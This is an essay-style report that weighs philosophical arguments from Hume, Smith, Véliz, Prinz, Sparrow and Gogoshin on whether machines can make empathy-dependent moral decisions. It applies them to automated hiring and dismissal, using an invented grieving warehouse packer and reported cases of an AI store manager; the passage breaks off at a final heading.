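# Whether machines can make moral decisions that call for empathy, and what follows for automated decisions at work

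## What the question is and the terms it needs

Employers use software to screen applicants, set shifts and rate performance, and some now consult it about whom to warn or dismiss. A common objection is that a machine should not decide whether someone keeps a job, because such decisions need empathy and a machine has none. This objection involves an old dispute in moral philosophy over whether moral judgement rests on feeling. It also involves claims about how empathy affects human decisions and what AI systems can do, which psychologists and computer scientists can test.

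In an invented case, a warehouse expects its packers to pack 100 parcels an hour, and one packer has met that target for six years. Then her husband dies. She comes back after a week, and for the next five weeks she averages 70 parcels an hour. The company's rules allow dismissal after four weeks below target, so a person or a system has to decide whether to dismiss her. Most people will probably feel that dismissing her would be wrong, at least this soon. But her colleagues have to pack the parcels she doesn't, and last year the company dismissed another packer for the same shortfall.

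People who argue about whether a machine could handle this tend to run four questions together:

1. Is the verdict right?
2. Did the decider notice what matters and weigh it properly?
3. Did the decider reach the verdict for the right reasons?
4. Did the company owe her a hearing by someone who could understand her?

A yes to one of these doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. A manager who tosses a coin and keeps her on reaches the right verdict without noticing anything about her situation. Another manager might read her file closely and see how much the bereavement and the six good years count for, but keep her only because a dismissal would look bad in the local paper.

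The hearing is harder to define. Suppose the company gets everything else right but decides without consulting the packer. She might still complain that nobody asked her, and it isn't obvious what she has lost. Perhaps a hearing is only a way of collecting facts (she might have said that her sister is moving in next week to help), in which case a good form would do, and a machine could in principle hear her case. Or perhaps she had a claim to be understood, whether or not that changed the outcome. Whether a machine could meet that claim depends on what counts as understanding and on whether it has to come from a person.

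### Performance, competence and agency

A moral consideration is a fact that counts morally for or against an action, such as a promise, a need or a harm. The death of the packer's husband and the extra load on her colleagues are moral considerations, but the day of the week is not. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says that a lie may be fine when it protects a surprise party but is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

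A 2026 *Nature* paper by May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere centers on the distinction between two things a test might measure. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable outputs, by whatever means. Moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The manager who tossed a coin performed well on that one occasion but did not show competence. Competence covers what the decision-maker notices and its reasons, as well as the verdict. It matters in practice because it should carry over to new cases. A system that spares this packer only because of how she happened to phrase her message may well dismiss the next widow, who phrases hers differently.

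Studies define moral competence differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, this definition does not specify why one does so. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weaker sense, the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and give a fitting judgement, and a stronger sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It holds that current language models lack competence in the stronger sense. Whether they have it in the weaker sense is disputed. May thinks they do not, while *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a much more optimistic account of their reasoning.

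The stronger sense is close to what philosophers call a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A guard dog can do great harm but is not a moral agent, and if it bites a visitor, people blame the owner.

### Three kinds of empathy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into"; before that, people mostly said "sympathy". Psychologists then broadened the term so much that, on one definition from 1969, a colleague who enjoyed the packer's misfortune would have counted as empathising with her, since he was reacting emotionally to her emotion. Three narrower notions matter for decisions like hers.

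Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels because they feel it. For example, a supervisor sits down with the packer and feels sad because she is sad. On stricter accounts, he must also be aware that his sadness is about her situation and not his own. Otherwise he has only caught her mood, as people catch panic in a crowd.

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily sharing it. A supervisor who has never lost anyone may still know that bereaved people sleep badly and lose concentration, and infer that a grieving employee's slump in performance will probably pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, inferring from a diagnosis of depression that someone is sad, but questions whether this should be called "empathy", because the word suggests knowing from the inside how someone feels.

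Empathic concern is caring about another person's welfare for that person's sake. A supervisor who feels it wants things to go better for an employee, and would want this even if her output made no difference to him.

These usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate in experiments, but in the packer's case one can be present without another, and which ones are present can change what happens to her. A supervisor who shares her grief may find it so unpleasant that he only wants to end the conversation. Psychologists call this personal distress, and it can reduce concern. A manager with excellent cognitive empathy and no concern might see that she is too exhausted to contest a dismissal and choose this week to dismiss her. Someone who feels no grief may still recognise that she is in need and want to help, and some writers think this detached recognition is enough for concern.

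*Individual differences in emotion regulation* reports near-universal agreement that the cognitive and affective components of empathy are separable, and cites an experiment by Kanske and colleagues that measured both at once and found them independent in behaviour and in the brain. Autism is one example of this separation. According to *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, research suggests that autistic people on average have low cognitive empathy but intact or even heightened affective empathy. They may find social situations confusing, but often care about others no less than other people do.

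Empathic concern has no settled place in this scheme. *Is empathy one of the Big Three?* lists it as a separate component alongside affective sharing and perspective taking, whereas *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Empathic Concern on Mental Health* follows a model that treats it as part of affective empathy. A finding that "affective empathy" improves some decision may therefore be a finding about concern. If concern is an emotion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, then a machine without emotions has none. If concern is more like a steady disposition to give weight to someone's welfare, it is less clear whether such a machine could have it.

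### Scoring systems and language models

In this report, "a machine" can mean at least two very different kinds of software. A scoring system turns recorded data about a worker into a number, a rank or a flag. In the packer's case, the data are five weeks of 70 parcels against a target of 100, and the result is a flag. Her husband's death is not part of the calculation unless somebody has recorded it in a form the formula uses, and refining the formula cannot supply the missing information.

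Recorded data can also be a poor measure of what an employer wants to know. People Matters' *AI in HR needs human judgement, not just blind automation* describes a working paper for the International Labour Organization by Janine Berg and Hannah Johnston, who warn against using screen time to measure how well someone does a job. One organisation had tried to detect a "growth mindset" from how often applicants used words such as "growth" and "learning" in interviews.

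A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read a description of a situation and answer in words. If the packer writes that her husband has died and she isn't sleeping, the model can connect this with the drop in her output, even though nobody built a data field for bereavement.

The clearest real case so far is a minor incident at a San Francisco shop that the startup Andon Labs runs through an AI manager called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as no issue. An attendance score would have recorded the 91 minutes but not the message. Luna took in the excuse, but that doesn't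 show good judgement, which would also require weighing it. The excuse covered only about a third of the delay.

Luna's other well-known decision, to recommend dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, bears on the question about reasons. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, relaying a report by *Time*, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a member of staff at the lab asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". The lab's co-founder conceded that the question was leading. Dismissal may have been right, and the co-founder thought that a human boss would have decided on it much sooner, but it is unclear whether Luna changed its recommendation because of the lateness or the hint. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at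 the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so Luna did not dismiss the worker alone.

The two kinds of software differ partly in the information they receive. A language model that gets only the packer's hourly figures is no better placed to judge her case than the scoring system, and neither is a manager who looks only at a dashboard. Still, the two differ enough that evidence about one rarely applies to the other. A scoring system that penalised a grieving worker shows little about how a language model would respond to her explanation, and a thoughtful answer from a language model does not justify the use of a scoring formula.

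### Which decisions are at issue

The main workplace decisions are hiring, scheduling, appraisal, discipline and dismissal, and they differ in how much judgement they need once the facts are known. Scheduling mostly involves matching availability to demand, and software may well do it better than a busy supervisor, except when someone asks to swap a shift to attend a funeral. Hiring and appraisal take more judgement, since the employer has to decide what good work looks like and whether the data capture it. Discipline and dismissal take the most. A rule can state when the company may act, as the warehouse's four-week rule does, but not whether it should act against a particular person at a particular time. Tussyadiah (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Should managers use AI to judge employees?* She accepts AI as an aid in recruitment, appraisal and shift allocation, but says that promotion,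 redundancy and dismissal require managers to understand context and consider exceptional circumstances.

These decisions can overlap, though. An appraisal score often triggers the disciplinary process, so a system meant only to rate performance may have partly decided the packer's case before any manager opens the file.

Managers already consult language models about these decisions. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) describes bosses turning to AI for major personnel decisions. A Greek news report, Skai's *Μπορείς να εμπιστευτείς το AI για την επόμενη αύξηση του μισθού σου;* ("Can you trust AI with your next pay rise?"), gives figures from a survey by the CV-writing site ResumeBuilder. Over 60% of managers said they used general-purpose AI tools to inform decisions about their staff, and more than half of those used them to help decide raises, promotions or dismissals. About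 20% often let the AI decide without human involvement. The survey was run by a company and relies on managers' own accounts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the practice clearly exists.

### The popular argument

The usual objection rarely comes laid out in steps. Sakshi Post's *AI Manager Fires Employee in San Francisco Experiment* remarks that workplace decisions can involve circumstances that "may require human understanding, empathy and judgment". The magazine Success writes of Luna's conduct as a manager: "She felt nothing at all." Put together, the thought is roughly this:

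1. Sound decisions about whether to dismiss, discipline or excuse someone need empathy.
2. Machines lack empathy.
3. So machines should not make these decisions.

The argument works only if "empathy" means the same thing in both premises. If it means affective empathy, the claim that machines lack it looks fairly safe for present systems, but the claim that sound decisions need it becomes very strong. It implies that a supervisor who reads the packer's grief accurately and cares what happens to her, but does not share her grief, could not decide her case soundly. If it means cognitive empathy, sound decisions almost obviously need it, since nobody can weigh her grief without some idea of what grief does to a person. But whether machines lack it is an empirical question. A scoring system that has no information about her grief can't work out what she is going through, whereas a language model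 perhaps can. If it means empathic concern, both premises are arguable. Concern would give a decider a motive to look past the hourly figure, though a conscientious manager might do so out of duty.

"Sound" is also ambiguous. If a sound decision is just one with the right verdict, a machine that reliably reached right verdicts would refute the argument, even if it felt nothing. But soundness may also require deciding for the right reasons or giving the packer a proper hearing, and then correct verdicts alone could not settle whether the machine's decisions were sound.

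The premises also don't establish the conclusion by themselves. Both could be true while the software still treated the packer better than the manager on duty would, since managers can be tired, prejudiced or indifferent. "Make" might mean deciding alone or recommending to a person who signs, and the difference matters a good deal to laws on dismissal by software.

Three philosophical views bear on different parts of the argument. Sentimentalism, the family of views on which moral judgement rests on feeling, offers the best defence of the premise that sound decisions need empathy, or at least some feeling. It has support in psychology, where *Empathy and moral judgment as psychological mechanisms of socially oriented consumption* calls empathy a widely recognised foundation of moral sensitivity. Sentimentalists who accept the popular argument also need the premise that machines lack the relevant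 feeling, which they mostly take from the ordinary belief that software feels nothing.

On another view, a moral decision belongs to a particular person who acts for reasons and answers for the result. Someone who holds this view can accept the argument's conclusion but reject its reasoning. They would say the problem with handing the packer's case to software is that nobody has decided it, and even a machine with perfect empathy might not solve that. Tussyadiah comes near this view when she says that good management means making decisions "for which someone is willing to be held accountable", though she doesn't mention empathy.

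Defenders of the remaining view deny that sound moral decisions need feeling, so they can grant that machines feel nothing and still reject the argument. They can add that empathy sometimes makes decisions worse. *All for One*, a study of moral reasoning in children, notes that empathic tendencies can introduce bias towards one's own group. A supervisor who likes the packer may feel much more sympathy for her loss than he felt for the colleague he dismissed last year.

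## The view that moral judgement needs feeling

Sentimentalism, a long philosophical tradition, would support people who object to software deciding the packer's case, though most of them have no theory of moral judgement in mind. In *Sentimentalism*, Kauppinen (2012) says that for sentimentalists, ethics is fundamentally a matter of human reactions such as outrage, admiration and blame. They see no need for a moral law that binds every rational creature.

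Someone who says that moral judgement needs feeling might mean that feelings explain how people come to judge as they do, that a moral judgement is itself a feeling, that we come to know right from wrong through feelings, or that right and wrong themselves depend on what people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* treats such views as logically independent. So even if sympathy and anger explain why humans judge as they do, something else might be able to judge well without them.

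### Hume on reason and action

David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People do some things because they think them a duty, and hold back from others because they think them unjust. He defends the second by arguing that reason discovers what is true or false, whereas desires and actions are neither, so reason can't directly contradict or approve of them. In his view, reason can influence conduct only by revealing that something we would care about exists or by showing us how to get what we want.

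The packer's supervisor can use reason to learn that her husband has died and that a month of shorter shifts would probably bring her output back. These facts will matter a great deal to him if he cares about her or about being fair. But he can know both facts and do nothing if he doesn't care about her, fairness, his reputation or the cost of replacing her.

Hume also compares a child who murders a parent to a sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it came from. The relation is the same in both cases, since one thing brings another into existence and is then destroyed by it. Nobody thinks the sapling wicked, so Hume concludes that our sense of guilt can't come from recognising the relation. The obvious objection is that the child chose to kill and the sapling didn't. Hume answers that a choice is only a different cause of the same relation. I suspect this will persuade few people who don't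 already agree with him, since the difference in cause may be exactly what they blame the child for.

Hume can also account for the manager who treats the packer decently out of duty and seems to feel nothing in particular. In a later work on the passions, he says that what people ordinarily call reason is often a calm passion that takes a long and general view, so on his account the dutiful manager does have feelings, though quiet ones.

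The theory avoids an obvious counterexample by allowing for passions so calm that a person barely notices them, but this weakens the case against machines. The argument then mainly shows that something has to move a person from belief to action, not that the person has to feel it. Many philosophers who agree with Hume about motivation think of a desire as a disposition to bring something about, and software with a goal might have such a disposition. To exclude machines, a sentimentalist also has to claim that caring must be conscious.

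### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith also asked what feature of human nature explains why we approve of something or blame someone. His answer, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), starts from sympathy, by which he means imagining ourselves in another person's situation and feeling what it would make us feel. The other person doesn't have to feel the same. Smith points out that we can feel for the dead, or for someone who has lost his reason and is laughing.

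On his account, we approve of a person's reaction when it matches the reaction we imagine having in their place. The packer's supervisor imagines losing his own wife, finds that he too would be slow and distracted for weeks, and so regards the packer's slump as fitting. He might lose that sympathy if she began shouting at her colleagues.

Sympathy in this raw form is far weaker than our concern for ourselves. In Smith's best-known example, a man in Europe who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow won't sleep tonight, but he will sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith explains this with the impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome. We learn to judge our own conduct as this onlooker would and to correct our feelings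 accordingly.

An impartial spectator of the warehouse feels for the packer, but also for the colleagues who are packing her share and for the worker whom the company dismissed last year over the same shortfall. He is not her friend, and he has no target to hit as the operations manager does. He is a much better model of a decent manager than someone who acts on whatever he happens to feel that morning. But he also raises an awkward question for sentimentalists, which is what corrects our feelings. Smith says that reason, principle and conscience restrain the man facing the loss of his finger, and that benevolence alone would be too weak. He can reply that the spectator still approves and disapproves by feeling, and only the standpoint has changed. But an opponent will suspect that the change of standpoint accounts for most of the correction, and that change sounds like something reasoning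 could bring about.

### Noticing, weighing and acting

When people say that a moral decision needs emotion, they may have any of three jobs in mind for it.

Feeling can help people notice that something matters. The packer's supervisor hears how flat her voice is, feels a pang, and stops thinking about the chart on his screen. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without feeling, a person's decisions would be "flat and without salience". This is a plausible account of how people notice things. But the supervisor could also learn of the death because she tells him, or because the company asks everyone whose output drops whether anything has happened. An unfeeling supervisor who never asked would miss it, as a scoring system would, but only because he lacked information that he could have got without feeling a pang.

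Another possible role for feeling is to settle how much a fact matters. Suppose the supervisor knows about the death, the extra load on the packer's colleagues and last year's dismissal. Nobody has a formula for weighing these against each other. The sentimentalist suggests that the weight of the packer's loss just is how strongly it moves a fair-minded person who has taken in the rest. I think this is the most interesting of the claims, because it's hard to say what else the weight would be. Véliz writes that for an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, with numbers for their weight. But the strength of uncorrected feeling is a poor measure, since the packer's loss isn't greater because her supervisor likes her. So a sentimentalist has to appeal to corrected feelings, which raises the same questions as Smith's spectator.

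Feeling's remaining job is to get the agent to act. The supervisor may see that dismissal would be wrong and still let the four-week rule apply, because fighting it means a tedious call to head office and would count against his own figures. Shame or concern might get him to make the call. Hume's argument is about this job, and it is where people and software differ most. If engineers have connected a system's output to the payroll, its verdict takes effect without anyone having to care. But the system may lack the impulse to go beyond its task, for instance by questioning the four-week rule itself.

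### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz supplies the claim about consciousness that Hume's argument leaves open. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves just like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and keep its promises, or insult and betray people, and would feel no guilt or compassion at any point. Véliz thinks that algorithms are a limited real-world version of this, since they already help to decide who gets hired or sacked. Put in steps, her argument is:

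1. Algorithms are not sentient: they have no experience of pleasure or pain.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one needs some experience of pain.
3. So algorithms do not understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. A being without this understanding cannot value anything or act for moral reasons.
5. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is not a moral agent.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

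She admits she can't prove the first premise, but notes that she can't prove rocks feel nothing either. She puts the burden of proof on whoever says that algorithms are sentient. That seems fair for a scoring system. A language model is a slightly harder case because it can produce fluent text about feelings, but this is weak evidence that it has them, since it learned to do so from human writing.

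The argument depends mostly on the second premise. For Véliz, empathy requires a general acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not the very experience in question. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and a supervisor who has never lost a spouse could presumably understand the packer. But "understand" could mean knowing what grief feels like, or knowing that it harms people, how it does so and roughly how badly. A machine without experiences lacks the first kind of knowledge almost by definition, but it is much less clear whether the second kind depends on the first. A person born unable to feel physical pain can learn that burns are terrible for other people and take care not to cause them. Véliz could reply that such a person has suffered in other ways and extrapolates from that. I don't know of a human case that would rule this reply out, since every human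 adult has suffered in some way.

Some of her supporting points fit older software better than newer software. She writes that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. This is true of an attendance score. But people do change a language model's recommendation by arguing with it, as Luna's staff did with one leading question, though that example could just as well show that the model was suggestible.

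Véliz also considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Part of her reply is that instructions can only give an algorithm proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but that rule would stop it from vaccinating children. Adding an exception for vaccines helps only until the next unforeseen case. At the warehouse, a rule against dismissing anyone within three months of a family death would protect the packer. But it would also protect someone who had barely met the uncle he lost, and it would not protect a worker whose closest friend had died. Language models don't work from a list of exceptions, so they may handle unusual cases better, but they may still have learned a subtler proxy.

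### Empathy without consciousness

DeBaets (2014) also believes that a moral machine would need empathy, but she is much more hopeful about building one. Her paper, *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, lists four requirements for a moral agent: a body through which it affects the world, the ability to learn from its actions, empathy in action, and an orientation towards the good. The body needn't look human, and the part that decides can be far from the part that acts. By "empathy" she means that the machine recognises others as having thoughts and needs of their own, works out what would harm them, and responds. It might measure tone of voice and signs of stress. It should also be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack before it rushes in to help.

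This is close to what this report calls cognitive empathy, together with a tendency to act on it. DeBaets says that emotion is necessary for machine morality, just as it is inherent to human rationality. But she denies that a machine needs anything like human consciousness, and regards its decisions and actions as at least as important as the processing behind them. She answers "Probably" when asking whether such machines are possible. So she accepts the popular argument's premise that a moral agent, at least, needs empathy to make sound decisions, but rejects the idea that machines must always lack it.

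Véliz would call DeBaets's robot a moral zombie. The two disagree about whether recognising a need and responding to it counts as moral understanding if the robot feels nothing, so better sensors wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Emotion without empathy

In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) calls himself a "good old-fashioned sentimentalist" and equates moral judgement with feelings of praise or blame. But he denies that moral judgement requires empathy, by which he means affective empathy.

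One of Prinz's arguments is that the emotion behind a moral judgement can differ from what the victim feels. If you rob someone, your victim may feel vulnerable and desperate, but I feel angry when I condemn you. A colleague who thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the packer is probably indignant at the company, which is not what the packer feels when she misses her husband. Prinz also gives cases in which there is nobody to empathise with. People condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and a person who resents being robbed isn't empathising with herself.

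Prinz also thinks children can learn morality without empathy. Punishment makes them afraid, sad or ashamed, and they imitate adults' outrage, so they come to associate bad feelings with hurting people even if they don't think about the victim. This is the most contested part of his case. Passos-Ferreira challenges it in *In defense of empathy*, and *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that empathy may still be necessary for at least some forms of morality to develop. In *Why does empathy matter for morality?*, Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019) object that his definition of empathy is too narrow. They have a point about the label, but Prinz anticipates it. He accepts that people may call concern "empathy", and he values concern more highly than empathy as he defines it. We can worry about a drug user who is enjoying her high, though sharing her feelings would never make us worry. But he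 thinks concern often follows a moral judgement, as when we worry about someone because we believe she has been wronged, so in those cases the judgement can't depend on the concern.

If Prinz is even roughly right, someone who wants to show that machines can't make moral decisions has to argue separately that moral judgement needs emotion and that it needs empathy. Hume's argument supports a role for some passion, but that passion needn't be shared grief with the packer. A supervisor's guilt about last year's dismissal would also qualify. Evidence that people with blunted emotions judge badly would likewise leave open which emotion they were missing. The popular argument is about empathy in particular, so a case for emotion in general isn't enough to support it. A sentimentalist could restate the argument in terms of anger and guilt, and the conclusion might survive, since machines presumably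 lack these too. But that would be a different argument, and training a machine to imitate empathy would not answer it.

Prinz's own view also has critics. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds that evidence from psychopathy, brain disease and disgust gives no sound basis for the claim that emotions constitute moral judgements. Jones (2006) discusses experiments in which hypnosis made people feel disgust and they judged accordingly. She argues that they ought to withdraw their verdict if they learned that hypnosis fully explained it, and that we can credit them with moral concepts only if we suppose they would. So a feeling isn't enough for a genuine moral judgement, which must also respond to reasons. Jones mentions an alternative, neosentimentalism, which holds that a moral judgement is roughly a judgement that a feeling such as anger is warranted.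 A person can judge that the packer's colleagues would be right to be angry at her dismissal without being angry themselves, so on this view perhaps a system that feels nothing could make that moral judgement too.

### Learning what matters from other people

Even if sentimentalists are right that nobody could have formed the idea of cruelty without ever having felt anything, it doesn't follow that each decision about cruelty needs a feeling. Imagine that a manager's father dies, and she is so struck by how little she can do at work for the next two months that she writes a bereavement policy. Ten years later she applies it to a man she hardly knows, and he keeps his job, though she feels nothing for him. Her decision may be sound, and it draws on what she once felt. A strict sentimentalist might say that she is now only following a rule, but that would make no difference to the outcome for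 the man.

In that example the manager had the feeling herself at some point. A language model never did, if Véliz is right that it isn't sentient, but it has a vast amount of text by people who did, including accounts of how bereavement affected their concentration and how their bosses treated them afterwards. It seems that a model could, in principle, learn from this text to notice what matters, though that leaves open whether it could learn how much each thing matters. Prinz points out that if you tell me my words hurt you, I can take your word for it and reproach myself without feeling your hurt. People also attribute sonar to bats without being able to imagine what sonar is like.

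Some versions of sentimentalism even make such learning easier. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes a view on which our sentiments detect objective properties in the way that our sense of warmth detects heat. People needed to feel warmth to start investigating heat, but a thermometer can measure heat without feeling anything. A system calibrated against enough human reactions might measure right and wrong in a similar way. And if right and wrong depend on human reactions, then a record of those reactions is a record of what the system is supposed to track.

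There are reasons to doubt that this would work well, particularly for the weighing. People write that they were furious or heartbroken far more often than they compare their loss with a colleague's third week of overtime. They also write as friends and rivals, whereas Smith's account calls for the reactions of an informed, impartial onlooker, and it isn't obvious how to recover those from many partial ones. People almost never write about some troubles because they are ashamed of them. And such a system is reliable only for the kinds of case on which somebody has checked it, which is a version of Véliz's worry about unforeseen cases. These are reasons not to trust the system blindly, but they don't depend on whether it feels anything, and someone who learned about bereavement only from letters to a newspaper would have many of the same gaps.

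### What the view implies at work

If Véliz is right, a company that dismisses the packer can't blame its software. She argues that treating algorithms as moral agents would excuse the people responsible and encourage recklessness, and that we should instead hold to account those who designed, commissioned, implemented and were supposed to supervise them. In the warehouse, these are the vendor, whoever bought the system and set the four-week trigger, and the manager who was supposed to supervise it. This demand is sensible even if Véliz is wrong about pain and understanding.

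It is also a demand about responsibility, which a company could meet while still letting software do much of the assessing. To justify banning software from making the decision at all, the sentimentalist has to add that every dismissal needs a moral judgement, made with the appropriate feelings, at the time of the decision. That would rule out much of what human managers do now. A regional manager who approves forty dismissals from a spreadsheet in a morning probably feels nothing about any of them. A person's signature on the letter wouldn't meet the requirement unless that person had taken in the packer's situation and been moved by it, or at least been open to being moved.

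Even if software isn't a moral agent, it doesn't follow that its verdicts are wrong. Véliz allows that an algorithm working from proxies might get it right sometimes or even most of the time. Suppose a language model sees only the packer's output and recommends dismissal, then reads her message and recommends keeping her on. The two recommendations can't both be right. If the model isn't a moral agent, it wasn't one either time, so the fault in the bad recommendation must come from something else, such as the missing message. Véliz's point about proxies does give a reason to expect mistakes, especially in unusual cases, but one has to check the verdicts to find out how often they happen and whether a manager would make fewer.

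## The view that moral decisions belong to a particular person acting for reasons

Even if somebody checked and found the software's verdicts on cases like the packer's to be as good as the best manager's, some philosophers would still object to letting it decide. They think that a moral decision has to belong to a particular person, who makes it for reasons they take seriously and will answer for afterwards, and that software can't be that person. Some versions of this view involve feeling, but it isn't the starting point.

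### Adam, Brian and Charles

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) develops this view from the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow begins with three invented people who need advice.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating him, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, he will most likely live for another decade, with a lower quality of life. Zack has left no instructions. He is a philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he has often put his family and friends first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. He does what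 it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to calculate it. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he accepts the diagnosis of an engineer at a garage that a friend recommended.

Nobody thinks worse of Brian or Charles. They would be foolish to ignore the advice, and if it turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves they made a sensible choice. Sparrow expects his readers to react differently to Adam, whose behaviour he calls a caricature of moral reasoning. Adam's thinking is too shallow, whereas it makes no sense to call Brian's arithmetic shallow or deep. And if Adam later decides he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, and the app's recommendation won't lessen it.

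Sparrow's explanation is that anyone competent could solve Brian's problem for him, because the same considerations count whoever does the sum, but no one else can settle Adam's dilemma for him. Adam's character and the way he faces the decision are part of what we assess. He can still choose wrongly, since Sparrow thinks that people can be mistaken about ethical questions. Tiredness may cause a mistake in arithmetic, but on this account thinking about a dilemma sentimentally or meanly is itself a moral mistake.

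Sparrow says that the value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A correct sum is correct even if it comes from someone who has never been right before, but when two people give the same moral advice in the same words, only one of them may have something to say. A widower who went back to work too early could tell the packer's supervisor things about grief that would sound glib from a young consultant. His life gives his words weight, and his face and voice help the supervisor see that he means them. A machine has no such life or face, so Sparrow thinks it can give moral advice only as a book can. He also denies that a machine could itself be ethical, however engineers program or train it, because none of its decisions would be decisions *for it* and we can't make sense of the idea that it might feel remorse for them.

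Part of this argument applies to human advisers too. Adam would look almost as shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists and done whatever they said. Sparrow would presumably agree, because he thinks that no adviser can relieve us of a moral decision. His claim about moral authority is specifically about machines, but it concerns how far to trust what somebody tells us. If a language model tells the supervisor that grief often impairs concentration for months, he can check this, and its truth doesn't depend on who wrote it.

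### Objections that Sparrow answers

Sparrow replies to the possible objection that ethics is a matter of opinion and Adam's only mistake was to defer to someone else's. If there were no right or wrong answers, Sparrow argues, any choice would have been as good as any other, so Adam would have had nothing to be torn about and deferring could not have been wrong.

Legal and personal responsibility are often separate, as Sparrow points out. Under strict liability, for instance, people can be legally responsible for what somebody else did, and a person can often satisfy a legal duty by delegating a decision with due care. This weakens the further objection that Brian and Charles own their decisions just as much as Adam does, because they will have to live with them and the law may hold them to what they chose. If the objection is about moral responsibility, it changes the example. Charles would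 face a moral question if his car might hurt a pedestrian, and that question would be his in the way that Adam's is. So a practical decision can involve both a question that anyone could work out and a moral question that belongs to the person who acts. At the warehouse, anyone can calculate the packer's average, but whoever dismisses her because of it is responsible for dismissing her.

Sparrow accepts that people may seek help with moral decisions. Asking for advice can show that someone is taking a matter seriously. Much of what they learn is factual, such as what Zack's quality of life would be if he survived. Advice on the moral choice itself usually offers a new way of looking at it. Sometimes anyone can give this kind of advice, for example by explaining how to compare expected benefits, but the most valuable advice, in his view, comes from somebody who has faced a similar dilemma.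 The person who asked must still make the decision.

In the packer's case, software could still collect the facts and point out considerations the supervisor had missed.

### Gogoshin's version of the case

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, a reply to Sparrow, changes the story to make the machine look better. In the new version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He thinks of tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He reasons that he knows his father best and that Hal knows him best, so he consults Hal, aware that there is no perfect answer and that he will be responsible for the outcome.

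Gogoshin doesn't expect us to condemn the new Adam, and most people probably won't. But the new Adam also behaves better than the old one. He agonises, sees why he needs help and accepts responsibility, whereas the old Adam considers the problem solved. We may be judging the new Adam less harshly because of his attitude, in which case our judgement is weak evidence about Hal.

Hal would also make an odd adviser at the warehouse. Gogoshin admits that Hal may have no values of its own, in which case it can only help Adam choose in line with his. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, discuss similar software for people who want to become more moral by their own values. This may suit a grieving son. But if Hal had spent years observing a harsh manager, it would accurately predict that he would dismiss the packer, and she would take no comfort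 in the decision reflecting his values.

Gogoshin's more important challenge is about remorse. In people, the capacity for remorse may be linked to empathy, which may be at the root of moral knowledge and motivation. But Gogoshin suggests that something might detect moral significance and be moved by it without being able to feel or express remorse. Sparrow says that a sentiment that is profound from a moral exemplar is banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that someone might read the tea towel, think it over and treat their friends better without knowing anything about who put the words there. Besides, most wrongdoing comes from failings such as selfishness, impulsiveness and inattention, and a machine might follow its own advice more reliably than people do.

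This is an argument that such a machine is possible, and Gogoshin gives no example of one. If a manager learns that a man he dismissed for lateness had been nursing his dying mother, remorse may make him try to put things right and look harder at the next case. It also shows the man that the manager understands what he did. Engineers could perhaps reproduce the practical effects with a system that reopens decisions when new facts arrive and adjusts its later recommendations, but its apology wouldn't be worth much. That is a good reason to want a person who will answer for the decision, but it doesn't show that the system failed to recognise why the mother's illness mattered.

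### Whether moral judgement can be written down

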